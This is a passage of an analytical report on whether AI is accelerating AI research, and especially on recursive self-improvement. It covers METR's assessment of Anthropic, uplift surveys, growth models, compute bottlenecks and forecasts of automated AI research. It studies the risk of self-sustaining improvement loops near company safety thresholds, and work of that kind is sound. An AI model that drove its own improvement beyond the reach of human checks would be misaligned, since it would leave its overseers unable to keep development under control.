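where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. He sets it at one half. If code rises eightfold and AI gives no help with anything else, research output rises by a factor of √8, or 2.83.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 3.07 under assumptions from poor to very good substitution. Kwa also rules out a strict bottleneck, where every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. With such a bottleneck, researchers could at most double their code, because eliminating coding time would only double the time they have for everything else.

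The weak point is the assumption that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase in lines is only a 4.4-fold increase in useful code. With that adjustment, a more cautious version of the model, in which AI helps less with critical code, gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also have AI write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for monitoring a long experiment. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree.

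A faster researcher still needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a company's research speed is roughly

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 for every researcher makes the company's research only 1.77 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview said the acceleration was "well short of" a lasting doubling caused by AI, and was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

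### What employees report

In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median respondent said AI multiplied a person's output by four. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees who used the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

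The October figure comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

METR had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. In its review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because other evidence supported it.

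People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In an early-2025 trial, METR had open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. As Kwa recalls, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Part of the slowdown may have come from inexperience with the tools, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff today. METR has since found this kind of trial hard to repeat because developers are too reluctant to work without AI.

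Estimates also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI made them 3x as fast but made their work only 1.4x to 2x as valuable. The gap may arise because the extra tasks they finish matter less. They estimated a gain in value of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, so they think the gain is growing, though its true size may differ from their estimates.

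### Tasks that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it can do most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

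This measure comes closer to capturing a self-improvement loop than code counts do, because it covers whole tasks. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and their errors could shift the result. The tasks that moved to Claude first were also probably the easiest to hand over.

Even an accurate share does not measure the speed-up. If 26% of the work that sets the company's pace took no time and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. A larger speed-up would need AI to help with the other 74% as well. AI does help there, so the index neither confirms nor rules out a doubling.

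OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that month that, by OpenAI's own measurements, a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

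The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks look flat. If he is right, AI was writing more code but had not yet improved to match on the harder parts of research. His argument covers only one company's tasks, and progress can still speed up while scores stay flat if AI saves enough time on the routine parts.

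In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first public model to be rated High for self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating covers a model's ability to speed up the development of new AI, and OpenAI responded with more monitoring. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, High meant an effect like giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A company can assign the rating based on tests of the model, so it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will be ready.

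### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

Their access was unusually broad. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a summary of what they saw:

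- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models
- records of training compute, and of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

Anthropic withheld a small amount of information. METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

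The main public result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

As a hypothetical example, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. Points on such an index have no fixed value in practical work, so this does not mean the models have become 1.9 times as useful.

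METR included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they made a difference to the result. Anthropic's system card for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7x without them, and its September card for Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5x. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

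### How much the estimate can move

The philosopher Toby Ord made a version of that argument after the assessment came out. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. In the invented numbers, if 5 of the 19 points came from such a gain, the other 14 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's own estimate is also about 1.4.

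METR reached the same figure using a different method when it included models from other companies. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case some of its progress would have been easier than advancing the state of the art. Or its models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9x (interval 1.5–2.8x) |
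| Haiku 5.5 system card, fewer unreleased models | About 1.7x |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4x |
| One-off gain for Mythos removed, by Ord | About 1.4x |
| Range across METR's choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, possibly 1.3x or 3x |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical uncertainty within one analysis. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also accounts for the choice of analysis and the unpublished evidence. Rodriguez notes that most versions of the analysis still gave results near 2. She also says that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison with other companies against public data, expecting to weaken METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

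All these figures describe tasks with clear answers that a computer can score, and progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Benchmarks can also understate a speedup. Scores in mathematics have hardly accelerated, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

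### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute has grown steadily, which would explain steady progress but not a doubling of the pace. This only partly answers Ord, because a company with steadily growing total compute can still put an unusually large share of it into one model.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. There is no comparison company that differs from Anthropic only in its use of AI, so the estimate depends on ruling out other causes and on judgement.

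Some of the reasoning is public. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of these could explain why it lasted. Researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas, and one described giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. They also saw early signs of Claude contributing to research by itself, although it still mostly assisted people.

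The timing is also consistent with AI contributing to the acceleration, which began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR believes other causes played a large role in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence for what sustains the acceleration now.

### How 12x and 2x can both be true

An employee who works 12 times as fast seems hard to reconcile with a company that improves its models twice as fast. Amdahl's law shows how both can hold. Let p be the share of the pace-setting work that AI speeds up, where pace-setting work is everything that determines when a better model is ready, including waiting for training runs. With a speed-up of 12 on that share and 1.9 overall,

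p = (1 − 1/1.9) / (1 − 1/12) = 0.52.

So the two figures are consistent if AI speeds up about half of this work twelvefold and doesn't speed up the rest. The table shows the same calculation for other overall speed-ups.

| Overall speed-up | Share of the work that is 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 31% | 1.45x |
| 1.9x | 52% | 2.07x |
| 2.8x | 70% | 3.35x |

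In the middle row, even unlimited help with the same half of the work would add little.

The calculation shows only that the figures are compatible. It takes the 12x at face value, and it assumes a fixed amount of work, whereas Anthropic's staff now write far more code than they used to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model that lets researchers take on more work. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her estimate has three steps:

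1. Progress comes from training compute and from better software. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better software takes researchers and experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, multiplying labour by some factor raises software progress only by its square root. Labour therefore has to rise by a factor of 4 to 9.
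3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months, the factor needed may be about 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12x from the Slack polls. The agreement does little to confirm either figure, because the polls are weak and she considers her own figure very uncertain. But her model explains why AI would have to speed up researchers' work by much more than 2x to double progress.

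If researchers become even faster, Amdahl's law predicts a ceiling on the total speedup, while Cotra's model predicts continued but smaller gains. The published figures don't show which model is more accurate.

### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing information. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

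Outsiders therefore have to judge the conclusions mainly by the benchmark index. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defends METR against Ord by pointing out that the index was not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but also that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, which its own team disagreed about. The hidden evidence might persuade a sceptic, but nobody outside can check it, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

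Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

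That report is also meant to show where the company stands against its own safety policy. The policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

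The margin between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so the index alone could not show whether the threshold had been crossed. Cotra quotes Anthropic as first writing, in its stock-market listing papers, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the company wrote in its latest filing that it has crossed it, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

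## Whether the gains build on one another

AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but a faster pace can later fall, hold steady or keep rising. Which of these happens depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than research uses up the easy ideas. Economists describe this with an equation based on a model of ordinary research that Charles Jones published in 1995.

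### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the computation. Let L be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β),

where c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the software improves.

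While people do the research, A can grow steadily only if L keeps growing. Each doubling of L then brings λ/β doublings of A, and this ratio is the returns parameter, r.

With full automation, AI systems supply the research effort. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. The table is based on the assumptions that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

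| r | Growth rate varies as | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A^(−0.3) | 1.23 times as long as the last | 28 months |
| 1 | Constant | As long as the last | 12 months |
| 1.2 | A^0.2 | 0.87 times as long as the last | 7 months |

If r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years, which is impossible for any real system. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually slow such growth into an S-curve long before that, but nobody knows at what point growth would slow in automated AI research. The equation is more useful for judging whether progress is speeding up than for predicting how far it will go.

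The most important assumption is full automation. If r is 1.2 and the work is fully automated, progress speeds up. But if people still do part of the work, so that each doubling of A brings only half a doubling of effort, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.4) and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before.

The equation also assumes that λ and β stay constant and that AI researchers can work in parallel just as usefully when there are more of them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI argued that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after automation.

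### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of r come from the history of human research. If both A and research effort have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort.

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that industries from farming to semiconductors need ever more research to keep improving at the same rate. Maintaining the usual rate of progress in chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over that period, effort doubled only about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, well above the 1 needed for a runaway loop, even though ideas became harder to find.

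The answer depends heavily on what counts as output. The same method gives an r of about 0.3 when applied to the productivity of the whole American economy.

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024. Their estimates were about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind to argue that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used values of r with a median of 1.2, ranging from 0.4, where the loop quickly fades, to 3.6, where it becomes explosive.

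Newer data have not narrowed it much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast AI software improves. The values of r below depend on the paper's assumption that research effort, meaning staff and computing power together, roughly triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
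|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, the largest models | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, 2024 estimate | 3x | 1.0 |
| All of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| All of training, 2026 estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

The effort figure is just as uncertain. If effort only doubled each year, every value of r in the table would be about 1.6 times as large. Researchers also estimate software progress indirectly, by taking the total improvement in models and subtracting what extra training compute would explain, so any error in the compute figure carries over into the software estimate. The public has had little reliable information on training compute since 2024.

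### When experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

Labour and compute are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, a company with many good researchers might run fewer experiments because they can work out on paper which ideas will fail. Labour and compute are complements if each is of little use without the other. If every idea needs a large test run, a thousand extra researchers will mostly wait for GPUs to become available.

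Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on labour L and experiment compute E, a common formula for total research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table shows what happens to R if automation multiplies labour by 100 and compute stays the same.

| σ | Relationship | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perfect complements | No change |
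| 0.5 | Complements | 2 times |
| 1 | In between | 10 times |
| 2.58 | Substitutes | 35 times |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the research effort. With σ above 1, there is no such limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If companies responded by shifting strongly towards compute, then compute and researchers are probably substitutes.

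The estimate of σ depends on how computing is measured. Counting raw computing power gave 2.58, which suggests that a software loop could run on a fixed stock of chips. Counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model gave −0.10, which is slightly below the lowest value the theory allows and is best read as perfect complements. Data from the same four companies therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Four companies over ten years are also a small sample, and they may have bought chips for reasons that had little to do with relative prices.

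The middle case, σ = 1, also raises the threshold for a runaway loop. In Greenblatt's rule of thumb, labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If labour grows in step with A and experiment compute stays fixed, progress speeds up only if 0.55r is above 1, which requires r above about 1.8. But more efficient software can let the same chips run more experiments. If the number of useful experiments also grew in step with A, the threshold would fall back to 1. The threshold therefore also depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

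Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to gather evidence, such as asking research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. A company could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute, which would be more convincing but much more expensive.

### A test for a loop that sustains itself

Their own model doesn't require full automation. They use it to examine whether progress would speed up if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the supply of chips, stopped growing. They call such a speed-up self-sustaining acceleration.

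The model follows one trip around the loop. More efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort makes the software more efficient. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three:

r × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency).

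If the product is above 1, each trip brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If it is below 1, the gains shrink.

The paper takes r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency has added about 4.5 points in past data. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

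The paper estimates the actual uplift per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. Even taken at face value, a fourfold uplift is only about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

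The strength of the loop is then 0.56. If an outside improvement doubles the software's efficiency, the loop adds another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. The loop more than doubles the effect of the original improvement, but its gains shrink toward zero without further improvements from outside.

Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the co-authors, call this calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), and say that the effect of capability on research is the most uncertain link. The staff survey probably overstates that effect. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point is probably rising, according to the paper. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

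A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it. If AI is good at improving one part of training but not another, the other part eventually takes up most of the training time. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

Hardware may also limit progress in software. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, a company gains nothing from better software until it has more chips.

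A self-improvement loop might keep accelerating only on tasks that computers can check easily. AI could then become far better at coding and mathematics without improving as fast at work where success is harder to measure.

### Whether METR's findings change the result

METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models now improve about 1.9 times as fast does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because a weaker loop can also raise the pace. In the model, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the progress from hiring and new chips by 1/(1 − s). Cotra estimated that software has to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. If AI caused all of that software speedup, s would be between 0.5 and 0.67, a range that includes the 0.56 calculated from the staff survey.

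This reading holds only if the loop has had time to settle at its new pace. If the pace is still climbing, s must be higher than the value inferred from these figures. Telling the two cases apart would require repeated measurements while staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, but METR's main figure is a single before-and-after comparison.

The uplift reported in the latest staff polls is close to the threshold for a self-sustaining loop but doesn't clearly exceed it. To reach that threshold, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have had to raise research effort by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or nearly 12. Staff reported an uplift of about 12 in October, but they were using a newer and presumably better model, so the average gain per point was probably still too small.

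The most recent step may have been larger, since the October figure was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Doubling the effort would be enough if the newer model were less than 4.5 points better, which is possible because Claude models had been gaining roughly a point a month. But the polls are still weak evidence, and they concern individual speed rather than total research effort.

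According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. METR is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. The findings make a self-sustaining loop seem more likely than it did in the summer, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether one exists.

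### Loops that turn at different speeds

The software loop is the fastest of several. The times below are rough and mostly come from cases described earlier.

| Loop | Length of one turn | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Code and kernels | Hours or days to find a change, months until a new model benefits | Testing and the next training run |
| Training data | Days for a round of post-training, months for a new base model | Generating data and training on it |
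| Chips | About two to four years | Design, manufacturing and installation |
| Chip factories | Four years or more | Construction and setting up machines |

A new chip factory can take years to start producing. TSMC, for example, started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began volume production there around the end of 2024. The chips then have to be installed in data centres before they can be used to design anything.

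A loop with small gains can improve a system faster than one with large gains if its cycles are shorter. A loop that makes software 10% more efficient each month more than triples its efficiency in a year, while one that doubles chip performance every three years improves it by only 26% a year.

But the fast loop relies on compute that the slower loops supply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and software efficiency grows threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year. If hardware stopped improving and spending stopped growing, software efficiency would have to grow about 11-fold a year instead of threefold to keep up that pace, which is 2.2 times as fast in logarithmic terms.

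Money also forms a loop, because a more capable model brings in revenue or investment that buys more chips for the next one. This loop can turn faster than the chip-design loop because the company can buy chips with existing designs instead of waiting for better ones. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, it could even sustain acceleration without faster software progress. It still depends on factories, electricity and permission to build. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

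### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Its main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for this milestone to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's own median had been around 2030.

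One analysis starts from an estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, assuming AI caused 80% of the increase in pace that METR found. It then projects forward using several methods.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Claude automates | Late 2027 |
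| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods rely on the same year of data from one company. The full model had also assigned the 1.7x a probability below 4%, even with the settings of the project's most aggressive forecaster. Keeping only the rare cases that match the 1.7x does not explain why the model was wrong. When the team also required the cases to match a slower pace in May, the predicted date moved later.

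The result is also much less surprising if the starting figure is lower. If the acceleration is 1.4x, as METR found when it included other companies' models, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then AI alone has made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, that is at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year.

Whether the gains build on one another depends heavily on whether AI learns to choose good experiments, an ability researchers call taste. In October, Jack Clark of Anthropic moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, after new results on scientific creativity and judgement. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports results from TasteVal, a test of taste. Performance doubled about every three months when measured by the compute needed for experiments, but every 14.6 months when measured by the quality of the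 final result on a fixed budget. Over a year, those rates produce gains of 16-fold and 1.8-fold respectively.

Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In February 2026, before the METR assessment, Kwa's simpler eight-parameter model predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that the METR report "is missing too much" to support such alarm.

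Progress could also slow if companies can no longer increase training compute as quickly. In November 2025 Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled this possibility on the assumption that software progress depends on growing compute, which rules out a loop that runs on software alone. Using OpenAI's projections of its future compute, they found that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Anthropic's progress is hard to reconcile with the strict form of that assumption, since it sped up without faster growth in training compute. But the speedup has lasted only a year, and growth in compute did not slow during that time.
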